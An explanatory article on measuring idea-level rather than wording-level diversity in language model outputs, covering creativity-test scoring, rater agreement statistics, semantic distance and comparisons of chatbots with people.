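# Measuring the diversity of ideas, not wording, in language model outputs

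## What counts as a different idea

Idea-level diversity is the variety in what a set of texts proposes, asserts or does, whatever words the texts use. Researchers want to measure it in the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots, because many people now ask the same few models for product ideas, story plots and research questions. If the answers all repeat a handful of ideas, those people have less to choose from. Psychologists faced this measurement problem earlier, when they had to score creativity tests, and many current methods borrow from theirs. Counting ideas is harder than counting words because researchers must first decide when two texts express the same idea.

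Three answers to the request "name a use for a brick" show how far the two counts can diverge:

- A: Use it to prop a door open.
- B: A weight that stops a door from closing.
- C: Use it to break a window open.

A and B are both doorstops and C is a burglar's tool, but a score based on shared words rates A and B as the more different pair. The Jaccard distance, a common diversity score that *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) applies to sets of stories, is one minus the fraction of a pair's distinct words that appear in both texts. A and C share five of their nine distinct words (use, it, to, a, open), so their distance is 0.44. A and B share only two of twelve (a, door), so their distance is 0.83. Dropping the small words (use, it, to, a, that, from) narrows the gap, but A and B are still further apart, at 0.83 against 0.80 for A and C.

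### Surface and idea

Surface-level diversity is variation in the form of texts: their words, grammar, layout and notation. A and B differ at the surface but share an idea, while A and C do the reverse. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, made the same distinction between diversity of form and diversity of content. They illustrated it with two sets of five replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The replies in one set range from "everything" to "nothing", while those in the other all mean "not much" in different words. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, split form further into vocabulary and sentence structure, and put meaning under content. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports low agreement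 between form-based and content-based measures, so a score of one kind is a poor substitute for the other.

Most people would agree that A and B are one idea. They would agree less on whether "hold a gate open in the wind" and "keep papers from blowing away" are also the same idea. Sorting uses by the object the brick acts on gives three ideas (a door, a gate and a stack of paper), while sorting by what the brick does gives one, a weight that keeps something in place.

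Trained people also differ in how finely they divide ideas. *MUSERAG* (Bangash, Veera and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which two research assistants had independently sorted the answers to five creativity tasks, about 1,140 per task, into groups that expressed the same idea. Both followed the same published coding rules, but one made 399.6 groups per task on average and the other 230.8, a 1.7-fold difference for the same answers. The first assistant mostly split groups that the second had kept whole, so their groupings were similar in structure but not in level of detail. A count of ideas is therefore of little use unless it can be compared with the count for another set of answers sorted in the same way.

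Researchers can decide how finely to distinguish ideas based on their purpose. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two outputs as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with the same plot and new character names is the same story. This rule still requires a judgment about what the user wants, and a person with a banging gate may want something that a person with a drafty study does not. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) describes diversity more generally in terms of elements, which may be words, sentences or whole answers, and the categories they fall into. Different understandings of diversity become comparable once researchers specify both.

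### The Alternate Uses Task

The brick example comes from the Alternate Uses Task (AUT), a creativity test that the psychologist J. P. Guilford devised. A person gets a fixed time to write down as many unusual uses as possible for a common object. A brick is a standard prompt. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) draws on 1,739 uses for a brick from 240 people, about seven each.

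*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) lists the four usual scores. Fluency is the number of ideas. Flexibility is the number of different categories among them, or in some versions the number of switches between categories. Originality is how uncommon the ideas are, which researchers measure by asking people to rate them or by counting how many others gave the same answer. Elaboration is the amount of detail. A person who wrote down only A, B and C would have a fluency of three and, if the scorer puts both doorstops in one category, a flexibility of two.

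The task suits work on language models because its answers come in a standard format. Wenger and Kenett (2025) chose it and two other creativity tests for this reason in *We're Different, We're the Same*. Models have habits of phrasing and layout that would make two of their essays look alike even if the contents differed, and a list of short uses leaves less room for those habits.

### One list, many runs, many models

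Flexibility describes a single list. Two other comparisons matter for models. Within-model repetition is how similar one model's answers to the same prompt are across repeated runs, where each run is a fresh conversation with no access to the earlier ones. Cross-model similarity is how similar the answers of different models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) calls these "intra-model repetition" and "inter-model homogeneity".

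Diversity within a response, across runs of one model, between models, and across prompts are different quantities, and a figure for one cannot stand in for another. If a model returns the same ten uses for a brick every time, each list could earn a high flexibility score, yet a hundred runs would yield a thousand answers and only ten ideas. If a second model always returns ten other uses, both models repeat themselves completely, but their similarity to each other is low. Two models may also each vary a great deal from run to run while drawing on the same pool of fifty uses. Guo and colleagues measured variety across different prompts, with one output per prompt. A model may write about a thousand topics in answer to a thousand prompts and still answer each prompt in only one way.

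Real models resemble the first imaginary one more than might be expected. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, had 99 people and 99 separate sessions of OpenAI's GPT-4o each propose ten fitness products, one at a time. They sorted every idea on three dimensions (fitness goal, psychological need and form of product) with 28 categories in all. Within a session, GPT-4o's ideas were as varied as a person's. Each further idea added an average of 1.023 new categories for GPT-4o and 1.020 for people, out of a possible three. Across sessions, GPT-4o's first ideas were less varied than people's. In groups of ten, people's first ideas covered 14.29 categories, GPT-4o's covered 8.71, and those of the newer gpt-5.6-sol covered 4.22. Any single idea already covers three categories, so ten separate sessions of gpt-5.6-sol began with nearly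 the same idea.

The difference follows from how a model writes. While it adds to a list, the earlier items are part of the text it responds to, and its training to follow instructions steers it away from repeating them. A fresh run has no earlier items to avoid, and every run starts from the same prompt and so from the same probabilities. If "doorstop" has a probability of 0.7 as the first answer, two independent runs will both open with it about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). People do not share one set of probabilities. Deng and colleagues describe human knowledge as partitioned, so that a birdwatcher and a software engineer begin from different places, whereas a model's training merges the writing of millions of people into a single distribution. They argue that within a session, early ideas constrain later ones for both people and models. Even there, at least one model did worse than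 people: Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview added only 0.895 new categories per idea.

Zhang and colleagues found the same split using a different count. They sampled ten independent answers to each prompt and counted those a user would find usefully different. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 out of ten and Claude 3 Opus 2.04, while a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, reached 6.74. On a smaller set of prompts, they asked for a different answer each time, with the earlier ones in view. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro then roughly matched the variety of eight human writers, who were members of the research team and probably less varied than the public. So the models could produce the other answers but seldom gave them unless asked for something different.

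It is less clear why separate models also resemble one another. Overlapping training data is a plausible cause, as is training on text that other models wrote, but Jiang and colleagues note that developers keep the relevant details private.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so researchers often compare them through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand of them, that a trained model assigns to a text so that texts used in similar ways get similar numbers. The list defines a direction in space, and the usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two such directions:

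cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose, with invented two-number embeddings, that A is (3, 4), B is (4, 3) and C is (5, 0). All three have length 5. The cosine similarity of A and B is (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96, that of A and C is 15/25 = 0.60, and that of B and C is 20/25 = 0.80. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, which gives 0.04, 0.40 and 0.20. The average of these, 0.21, is the pairwise distance of the set, a widely used diversity score. (Semantic distance applies the same formula to an answer and its prompt, and serves as a score for originality.)

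In this example the doorstops come out close together, as they should, but real embeddings don't always track ideas this well. Deng and colleagues give two human suggestions, one to eat more fruit and vegetables every day and the other to eat plenty of fruit daily, with examples. Their similarity is only 0.37, while two ideas from a model, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, score 0.71. The researchers attribute this to wording, since people phrase one thought in many ways and a model phrases many thoughts in one way. That explains the fruit pair better than the product pair. Both smart products have sensors, tracking and a companion app, which are features of the proposals themselves, and a person who sorts coarsely could fairly call them one idea. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) even suggests the opposite about wording, because in its comparison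 with human judgments, embeddings of whole responses captured content only partially and form hardly at all. The two studies looked at different kinds of text, short product ideas and full responses, but neither supports treating cosine similarity as a direct measure of shared ideas.

A raw similarity score also needs a baseline, the value to expect when there is no convergence. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 models. The average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison. Two suggested uses for a brick will be more similar to each other than to a recipe because they share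 a topic. They attribute much of the reported effect to this shared topic, but not all of it.

### Temperature and post-training

Sampling temperature and post-training often come up when researchers ask why a model's answers vary or don't. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The sampling temperature T divides the scores before this conversion, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, they have 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2, and 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5. Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Developers first show it examples of good answers and then reward the kinds of answer that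 people prefer, which turns a "base" model into one that follows instructions.

Raising the temperature does little to diversify ideas. When Deng and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o, the number of distinct category combinations among 990 ideas rose from 89 to 97, compared with 209 for people. At 2.0, the text was often garbled. Tevet and Berant had concluded from tests on earlier models that such settings mostly change form. The newer gpt-5.6-sol has no temperature setting. Post-training seems to matter more. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, a review of earlier work, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) report that studies identify post-training as the main cause of narrower output more consistently than any other factor.

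### Ways to check a measure

Researchers check diversity measures, and the conclusions they draw from them, in several ways:

1. They have several people score the same answers independently and see whether the scores agree. Where people disagree widely, an automatic score has no firm target to match.
2. They correlate an automatic score with human ratings of the same answers. The score may come from embeddings or from a language model judge, a model that researchers ask to rate answers or to decide whether two of them share an idea.
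3. They run the measure on material whose ideas they already know, such as five paraphrases of one reply beside five different replies. Answers A, B and C are a very small test of this kind.
4. They give people and models the same task, or many models the same prompt, and compare the spread of answers. A measure that mixes up wording and ideas can exaggerate the gap here.
5. They follow the measure across successive releases of models, which requires the same prompts and the same sorting rule each time.
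6. They change how a model is trained and look for a change in the diversity of its answers. Only this kind of check involves a deliberate change to the model itself, so it gives the most direct evidence about causes.

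## How people rate originality, and how far raters agree

Psychologists score originality by hand, either by counting how many people gave an answer or by asking raters to judge it. Researchers now apply both methods to the output of language models, and they often treat human scores as the standard that an automatic score has to match. Any weakness in the hand methods therefore also affects the automatic ones.

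### Counting rare answers

Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan formalised rarity scoring in 1965. *A snapshot of creativity* (Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum, 2009) describes the procedure. Researchers type out every answer to a prompt and compare each one with all the others. An answer that only one person gave scores 1, and every other answer scores 0. A person's uniqueness score is the sum of these points.

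The comparison takes judgment as well as time. A large study can have tens of thousands of answers, and the scorer has to decide, for example, whether "a brick walkway" and "a brick path" are the same use. Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008), in *Rejoinder*, a reply to critics of their own scoring method, point out that such decisions are ratings too. When one person makes them all, nobody can estimate how much the scores depend on that person. The unequal group counts of the two MUSERAG assistants suggest that the scores may depend heavily on the scorer, because someone who sorts answers into narrower groups will find more answers that only one person gave.

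Later versions replace the all-or-nothing rule with degrees of rarity. One method subtracts an answer's relative frequency from one. In an example from the review *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests*, a unique answer has a frequency of 1/143, or 0.007, and so earns 0.993, while an answer that half the sample gave would earn 0.5. Other researchers use cut-offs. In *Development and validation of interactive creativity task platform*, which asked for unusual uses of bamboo chopsticks, an answer earned no points if its frequency was above 5%, one point between 2% and 5%, and two points below 2%. The long-established Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking give credit for any answer that is "not unoriginal", a standard that stays the same however many people take the test.

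Without a fixed standard of that kind, rarity depends on sample size. Among 20 people, most answers will be unique because there are few others to match. If 200 more people join, many of those answers will no longer score as unique. So uniqueness scores from 20 runs of one model and 200 runs of another can't be compared, since the second model would look less original even if the two behaved identically.

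The make-up of the sample matters as much as its size. Suppose one person in a sample of 100 proposes grinding a brick into pigment, and a model proposes it in 60 of 100 runs. Under the chopstick rule, the answer earns two points when researchers compare it with the human answers (1%) and none when they compare it with the model's (60%). If they pool the two samples, the answer's frequency is 61 in 200, or 30.5%, and the person who thought of it loses both points because the model often gives the same answer.

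Whether rarity scoring can detect convergence depends on the comparison sample. All 60 of the model's pigment answers look original when compared with human answers, which hides the repetition, but they all score zero when compared with the model's other runs. Detecting repetition therefore requires comparing a model's answers with its other runs, though the resulting scores don't reflect how rare an idea is among people.

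### More answers, higher scores

Rarity scores also rise with fluency, the number of answers a person gives. If every answer has a 10% chance of being unique, a person who gives 5 answers can expect half a point and a person who gives 20 can expect two, although their ideas are equally good on average. Cut-offs of 5% or 10% have the same problem, because each extra answer is another chance to pass.

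Silvia and colleagues cite very high correlations between fluency and uniqueness in real data: 0.89 in Wallach and Kogan's own data, and a median of 0.88 in the large sample behind the Torrance norms. At 0.88 the two scores share about 77% of their variance (0.88²), and Silvia and colleagues consider them interchangeable. Torrance and others replied that creative people simply have more ideas, so the scores ought to rise together. That argument has some force for people, who all have the same time limit, but it is weaker for a model, which can produce a long list in seconds. In Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, GPT-4o gave 43.8 uses on average and people gave 15.6, so any summed score would favour the model because of the number of ideas alone.

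Averaging removes most of this advantage. In the example above, both people average 0.1 points per answer. But an average penalises a person who has two excellent ideas and then keeps writing, since every dull addition lowers the score. Top-two scoring avoids this by counting only the two answers that each person picks as their best. Silvia and colleagues report that top-two scores correlate only modestly with fluency, and sometimes negatively.

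Top-two scoring is less reliable because two answers carry less information than ten. *Don't Throw the "Bad" Ideas Away* compared scoring methods on more than a dozen creativity tasks. Scores based on a person's best one or two ideas could be more precise than averages, but only when the statistical model also used the originality of the remaining answers as auxiliary information. Top-two scores also depend partly on whether people can recognise their own best ideas.

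### Asking raters

Instead of counting, researchers can ask people how creative an answer is. Teresa Amabile set out the best-known version of this method, the consensual assessment technique, in 1982. Participants all follow the same instruction to make something, such as a poem, a collage or a story. Several experts in the field then rate the products independently, using their own sense of what is creative, without training or set criteria. The researcher checks that the experts agree and averages their ratings. Amabile defined a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is, so agreement is part of the definition of creativity as well as a check on the measurement. Because the experts judge the products relative to one another, a 4 in one study may not mean the same as a 4 in another.

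It is hard to say who would be an expert on uses for a brick. In 2008 Silvia and colleagues proposed a version for such tasks with ordinary research assistants as raters, and their 2009 paper describes how it worked with 226 students:

1. The students had three minutes to list creative uses for a brick, and another three for a knife. The instructions told them to be creative.
2. Each student circled the two best answers on each list.
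3. The researchers typed out all the answers, corrected the spelling and sorted them alphabetically. The raters could not tell who had written an answer, how long that person's list was, or whether the person had circled it.
4. Three assistants each rated every answer from 1 ("not at all creative") to 5 ("very creative").
5. The two circled answers determined the student's score.

The assistants judged the answers by three criteria, which go back to Guilford's research in the 1950s. An uncommon idea is one that few people in the sample have. A remote idea is far from what people usually think of, and a clever one is smart, funny or insightful. The raters combined all three criteria into one score. The 3,224 answers required 9,672 ratings, and the authors warn that such a project takes at least three committed raters and several weeks.

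They also tested a quicker method called snapshot scoring, in which a rater reads a student's whole list and gives it a single mark. It needed only 1,356 ratings, but the scores were less closely related to other information about the students. Five personality traits explained 48.3% of the variance in top-two scores but 15.5% in snapshot scores.

Combining the three criteria in one rating makes it hard to interpret, because, as Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018) note in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, nobody can tell how each rater weighed them. They were also wary of the word "common". A rater who has just read thirty suggestions for decorating with bricks may mark down the next one for being common, even though it is more imaginative than building a wall. Their own scale runs from "very obvious/ordinary use" to "very imaginative/re-contextualized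 use". The effect of repetition would be worse with many answers from one model. If 70 of 100 answers suggest using a brick as a doorstop, raters may give lower marks as they read, by an amount that depends on the order of the answers.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers describe agreement between raters with several statistics, and the same ratings can yield very different values. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers:

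ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(raters) + V(residual))

V(answers) is the variance between answers, V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and V(residual) is everything else. An ICC of 1 means that all the variation comes from the answers. The Pearson correlation, r, and Cohen's kappa are also common. Pearson's r shows whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, regardless of strictness. Unweighted kappa measures how often two raters give exactly the same score, corrected for the matches that chance would produce.

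Suppose one rater gives four answers the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a second rater gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The second rater ranks the answers in the same order and always scores them one point higher, so r is 1.00. The one-point difference makes V(raters) 0.50, and V(answers) is 1.67, so the ICC is 1.67/2.17 = 0.77. The raters never give an answer the same score, although chance alone would produce a match 19% of the time, so kappa is (0 − 0.19)/(1 − 0.19) = −0.23.

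Some versions of the ICC leave out strictness, and some describe the average of several raters instead of a single one. The average is more reliable because the raters' individual errors partly cancel out. If R is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

R(k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

The formula follows from the definition of R as s/(s + e), where s is the variance that comes from the answers and e is the error variance. Averaging k independent ratings leaves s unchanged and divides e by k, so the reliability becomes s/(s + e/k), which rearranges to the formula. With a single-rater reliability of 0.40, four raters reach 1.6/2.2 = 0.73. Six reach 0.80, a conventional standard for good reliability, and twelve reach only 0.89. In *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load*, three judges rated uses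 for everyday objects on a five-point scale. The ICC was 0.661 for a single judge and 0.854 for the average of the three, as the formula predicts.

Adding raters reduces only some of the error in originality scores. Hass and colleagues had three people rate answers from 80 of Silvia's students and divided the variance in the scores among students, raters and prompts. For the Alternate Uses Task, differences in the raters' strictness accounted for 26.6% of the variance, but differences in how they ordered the students accounted for only 1.2%. Another 20.4% arose because students who did well with a brick often did less well with a knife, and adding raters cannot reduce this. With two prompts and three raters, the reliability of a student's score was 0.65. By the same calculation, ten raters would raise it only to 0.69, while Hass and colleagues found that four prompts and three raters would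 raise it to about 0.80. A ranking of models based only on uses for a brick has the same weakness, however many people rate the answers.

### Why raters disagree

Fatigue is one cause of disagreement among raters. Beaty and Johnson (2020), in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, observe that raters are often undergraduates who have to score thousands of answers with little guidance. They link the resulting fatigue to poor reliability, citing 2017 work by Forthmann and colleagues on how the mental workload of rating affects disagreement.

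Agreement also depends on the kind of answer. Hass and colleagues used the Consequences task, which asks what would happen if, for instance, people no longer needed sleep. The answers describe imagined chains of events, which are harder to judge than a new use for a knife. Differences in raters' strictness accounted for 56.9% of the variance on this task, about twice the share for alternate uses. The researchers estimated that three raters would need at least eight prompts, compared with four for alternate uses. If complexity is the reason, raters may disagree more about answers from language models, which tend to be longer and more detailed than people's. Dumas, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?*, call some disagreement inevitable, even among trained judges.

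Whether raters need expertise seems to depend on what they are rating. When 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated the same 205 poems, the non-experts agreed poorly with one another and their ratings did not match those of the experts. For simple uses of objects, Hass and colleagues hired raters online, who had instructions but no training and each earned $16 for scoring about 2,000 answers. Their average scores correlated at 0.80 (brick) and 0.82 (knife) with those of Silvia's research assistants. People can apparently judge uses for familiar objects without training, but the same may not hold for the stories and research ideas that people now ask models to write.

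### What training does to the figures

Published agreement on originality varies widely. *S-DAT* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) describes a dataset in which people gave one imaginative use for each of two objects. Two independent judges scored the answers from 1 to 5, and their scores correlated at 0.66. In *Emotion Induction Modulates Neural Dynamics Related to the Originality of Ideational Creativity* (Khalil, Frühholz and Godde, 2025), two experienced raters scored students' answers on the same scale, with a kappa of 0.87. Domanti and colleagues report an ICC of 0.93 for two university students who served as raters.

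These figures cannot be ranked directly. The correlation of 0.66 is the reliability of a single judge, and the average of both judges would have a reliability of about 0.80. If the ICC of 0.93 is for the average of the two students, a single student's reliability would be 0.87. The kappa cannot be converted to this scale, but if it is unweighted, the two raters gave identical scores to at least 87% of the answers. That is very high for a judgment as loosely defined as originality, and suggests that they applied much the same rule.

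Training is the most likely reason for the gap. The two students in the Domanti study practised until they agreed consistently with each other and with expert raters. Their ICC therefore shows that people can be taught to apply a particular standard, whereas the 0.66 is closer to how well two people agree when they haven't been taught one. The students' ratings also varied little, with 94% of the scores at 2.0. An ICC depends on differences between answers, so the 0.93 must rest largely on the few answers that both students scored differently from the rest. It gives little evidence of whether they could tell the other answers apart.

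Some researchers also have raters discuss any large disagreement until they settle on a score. Beaty and Johnson note that many studies of creativity tasks skip this step, probably because it takes so long. If researchers calculate agreement after the discussion, the figure reflects the discussion. Even a figure calculated beforehand may be a poor basis for the Spearman-Brown formula, which holds only if the raters' errors are independent. If two raters learned the same mistaken rule, such as giving a 4 to anything funny, they will make the same errors, and averaging their scores will not remove them.

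Psychologists disagree about whether to train raters. In response to the 2008 method, Soonmook Lee argued that a couple of trained raters are better than many independent ones, because each added rater increases the chance of recruiting someone with eccentric judgment. John Baer argued that independence is what makes consensual assessment valid. Silvia and colleagues had given their assistants little training for the same reason, and they expected agreement among them to be near the lower end of what is possible. Training makes sense if a study needs a consistent standard for comparing two models, but it hides disagreement that is part of the result if the aim is to learn whether people find an answer original.

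### Agreement on answers and agreement on sets

When independent raters agree closely, they are responding to something in common in the answers, and a second group of similar raters would probably give similar scores. Their ratings therefore give an automatic score a stable target. But the raters could still be wrong about originality, because they may share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

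Agreement between raters doesn't show whether a set of answers is diverse, because raters score answers one at a time. Suppose that a model produces a hundred different uses for a brick, and two raters agree on every score, giving 50 of the uses a 2 and the other 50 a 4. A second model produces only two uses, each in 50 different wordings, and both raters give every version of one a 2 and every version of the other a 4. Both sets have an average score of 3.0 and an ICC of 1, although the first contains 50 times as many ideas. Good instructions make the two sets harder to tell apart by their scores. Hass and colleagues told their raters to give similar scores to similar answers, such as "door stop" and "hold a door open", so a careful rater gives a repeated idea the same score every time.

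Researchers can ask raters to judge repetition directly, either by deciding whether two answers express the same idea or by sorting a whole set of answers into groups. Agreement on these judgments is a different measure from agreement on originality.

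## Semantic distance checked against human ratings

Three raters need several weeks to score a few thousand answers by hand, but a language model can produce that many in an afternoon. Psychologists were looking for a substitute for raters before chatbots existed, and the most common one is semantic distance, which a computer calculates from an answer and its prompt.

### From remote associations to a formula

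The method comes from the associative theory of creativity, which the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick set out in 1962. The theory holds that creative ideas connect weakly related concepts. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, describe how it explains differences between people. In a "steep" structure of associations, "brick" calls up "wall" and "house" so strongly that little else comes to mind. In a "flat" structure, the associations are closer in strength, so remote ones come up more often. If the theory is right, an answer's distance from its prompt should be a sign of originality.

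Embeddings of single words give a way to measure remoteness. A program derives one fixed embedding, or vector, for every word from a large collection of texts. "Hammer" ends up near "nail" and far from "tissue". The semantic distance between a prompt with vector p and an answer with vector a is

distance = 1 − cos(p, a)

It can run from 0, when the vectors point the same way, to 2, when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the prompt is "shovel" and someone answers "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase":

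1. The researcher corrects any spelling mistakes and drops filler words, here "for", "a" and "to".
2. The program looks up the vectors of "shovel" and of the five remaining words: fling, tennis, balls, dog and chase.
3. It combines the five answer vectors into one.
4. It computes the cosine between that vector and the one for "shovel". If the cosine is 0.37, the distance is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63.

The third step can change the score considerably, because a program can either add or multiply the word vectors entry by entry. In an invented example with two-number vectors, the prompt is (4, 3) and the two words of an answer are (−1, 2) and (4, 2). Adding the words gives (3, 4), which has a cosine of 0.96 with the prompt and a distance of 0.04. Multiplying them gives (−4, 4), which has a cosine of −0.14 and a distance of 1.14. Real vectors have hundreds of entries and the gap is usually smaller, but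 the same answer can still be close to the prompt under one rule and far from it under the other.

### The SemDis studies

Beaty and Johnson ran the best-known test of the method on SemDis, their free online tool for calculating semantic distance. SemDis uses five word spaces, each a set of word vectors built with one method from one collection of texts. Three come from training a program to predict a word from its neighbours in various mixtures of web pages, film subtitles and reference texts. The fourth, TASA, is built from counts of which words occur together in school textbooks and literary works, and the fifth, GloVe, from similar counts in Wikipedia and news articles.

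Beaty and Johnson estimated latent variables rather than simply averaging the five distances. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model infers from what several imperfect measures have in common. One captured what the word spaces agreed on, and another captured what the human raters agreed on. The model set aside whatever was specific to a single space, rater or object.

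In the first study, 171 adults listed uses for a box and a rope, and four people rated the answers from 1 to 5. When the program multiplied the word vectors, the latent variables for semantic distance and human ratings correlated at 0.91. When it added them, the correlation was −0.37, so people with higher distances tended to get lower ratings. The other four studies used multiplication.

| Study | People | Task | Correlation with human ratings |
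|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | Uses for a box and a rope | 0.91 |
| 2 | 142 | Uses for a box and a rope | 0.75 |
| 3 | 133 | Uses for a brick, over ten minutes | 0.45 |
| 4 | 62 and 56 | A creative verb for each of several nouns | 0.49 and 0.73 |
| 5 | 58 | Four creative nouns for each of eight nouns | 0.85 |

Beaty and Johnson attribute the low figure for the brick to the use of a single object. The model needs at least two objects to separate a person's general originality from how well that person happened to do with one of them, such as a box. The brick's correlation of 0.45 leaves about 80% of the variance unexplained.

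In the fourth study, raters judged the verbs separately for novelty, creativity and appropriateness. In the second of its two samples, distance correlated at 0.95 with novelty, 0.73 with creativity and −0.93 with appropriateness. Distance therefore measures novelty very well when answers are single words, but it also rises as answers become less appropriate, and creative answers are supposed to be both novel and appropriate.

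In the fifth study, two of the three raters agreed less with each other (a correlation of 0.61) than with distance scores from one of the word spaces (0.69 and 0.80). But if ratings and distance were nearly interchangeable, they should correlate similarly with other traits. Openness to experience, a personality trait often linked to creativity, correlated at 0.30 with ratings and 0.03 with distance in the first study, and at 0.57 and 0.19 in the brick study. These samples are small, so each figure is uncertain, but the 0.91 probably overstates how well distance can substitute for raters.

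### From people to single answers

The 83% figure describes differences between people, after a model has removed much of the measurement error. Anyone comparing the originality of two answers has only raw scores. Even in the first study, one rater's scores for an object correlated with the distances from one word space at only 0.21 to 0.57. Those correlations used scores averaged over each person's whole list, and scores for single answers are noisier.

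The loss follows a standard formula. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of two scores, the correlation a researcher observes is

r(observed) = r(latent) × √(R₁ × R₂)

Take the latent correlation of 0.45 from the brick study, and suppose that single answers have a reliability of 0.50 for distance and 0.40 for one person's rating. These two reliabilities are invented but not extreme. The observed correlation is then 0.45 × √0.20 = 0.20, and distance explains only 4% of the variance in the ratings. With the same reliabilities, even the latent correlation of 0.91 from the first study would shrink to 0.41. A low raw correlation for single answers can therefore go together with a much higher latent one for people. (The formula also assumes that the underlying relationship is equally strong for people and for answers, which may not hold.)

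Semantic distance agrees somewhat better with human ratings when both are averaged. Koivisto and Grassini asked 256 people for uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle, and had six raters score their answers along with answers from chatbots. The raters' average scores had a moderate correlation of 0.55 with average semantic distance. These averages were very reliable, with intraclass correlations between 0.88 and 0.93, so error in the ratings can explain little of why the correlation wasn't higher.

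### What else moves the score

**Length.** In the first SemDis study, longer answers had lower distances when the program added word vectors (a correlation of −0.25 with word count). Beaty and Johnson cite earlier work by Forthmann and colleagues that found the same problem, known as elaboration bias. Removing filler words reduces it. When the program multiplied the vectors instead, longer answers had higher distances (a correlation of +0.47), likely because each further word multiplies the entries by numbers of either sign, which scrambles the vector's direction. A scrambled vector is at roughly a right angle to the prompt's vector, which puts the distance near 1, and the average distances in this study were between 0.86 and 0.98.

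Beaty and Johnson count the reversal as an improvement because human raters also preferred longer answers, with a correlation of 0.41. But part of the agreement between the computer's scores and the human ratings may then come from length. Even if word count were the only link between them, they would correlate at about 0.19 (0.47 × 0.41). This is a serious problem when scoring language models, whose answers tend to be long unless the prompt limits them.

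The quality of the scores depends partly on the object people are asked about. *Semantic Distance and the Alternate Uses Task* (Beaty, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examined 46 objects using answers that 175 people had spoken in a brain scanner, one use for each object. Only 13 of the objects, including brick, knife, pencil and sock, measured the same underlying ability well enough to recommend. The paper advises using as many objects as time permits and avoiding compound prompts such as "guitar string".

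How well semantic distance matches human ratings varies with the word space and the prompt. In the second SemDis study, distances computed in the TASA word space for the prompt "box" correlated with the three raters' scores at −0.06, 0.06 and 0.03, all close to zero. For "rope", with the same participants and raters, the correlations were 0.32, 0.42 and 0.40. *Applying Automated Originality Scoring* compared three word spaces on the verbal Torrance tests and found GloVe the most reliable and valid. All three worked better for unusual uses than for a task about the consequences of an improbable event.

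Nonsense answers can score high on semantic distance because random words are usually far from the prompt. Someone asked for uses of a brick who answered "parliament" would get a high score, even though that isn't a use. Beaty and Johnson acknowledge that people could "hack" the score this way and tell researchers to screen the answers first. In earlier work they cite on the verb task, distances were lowest when people gave common verbs, higher when they tried to be creative, and highest when they gave random verbs. The scale therefore has no cutoff between original and irrelevant answers.

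Researchers have tried to fix the method. *A mad method to assess idea novelty* proposes "maximum associative distance", which uses only the word in the answer that is furthest from the prompt. Others have switched to language models trained on human ratings. *Semantic Scoring*, the web page for Open Scoring's distance tool, now recommends such a model for most purposes because it correlates better with human ratings, at 0.81.

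### Two early comparisons with chatbots

In spring 2023, Koivisto and Grassini tested ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT with GPT-4, and Copy.ai. Each chatbot had 11 separate sessions with the same four objects as the 256 people. The researchers asked for one to six ideas per object, to match the human lists, and limited each idea to three words because the chatbots would otherwise have written much longer answers than people did.

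The chatbots sometimes put "DIY" in front of an idea, as in "DIY cat bed" for a box. They did so 14 times in roughly 430 answers, while the 256 people did so twice. The extra word raised the SemDis score even though "DIY cat bed" and "cat bed" are the same use, so Koivisto and Grassini deleted it everywhere. They also removed openings such as "make a" and "use as a". After the editing, the chatbots still averaged a higher SemDis score than people (0.95 against 0.91). The raters, who did not know that any answers came from AI, also rated the chatbots' answers higher (2.91 against 2.47 on the five-point scale).

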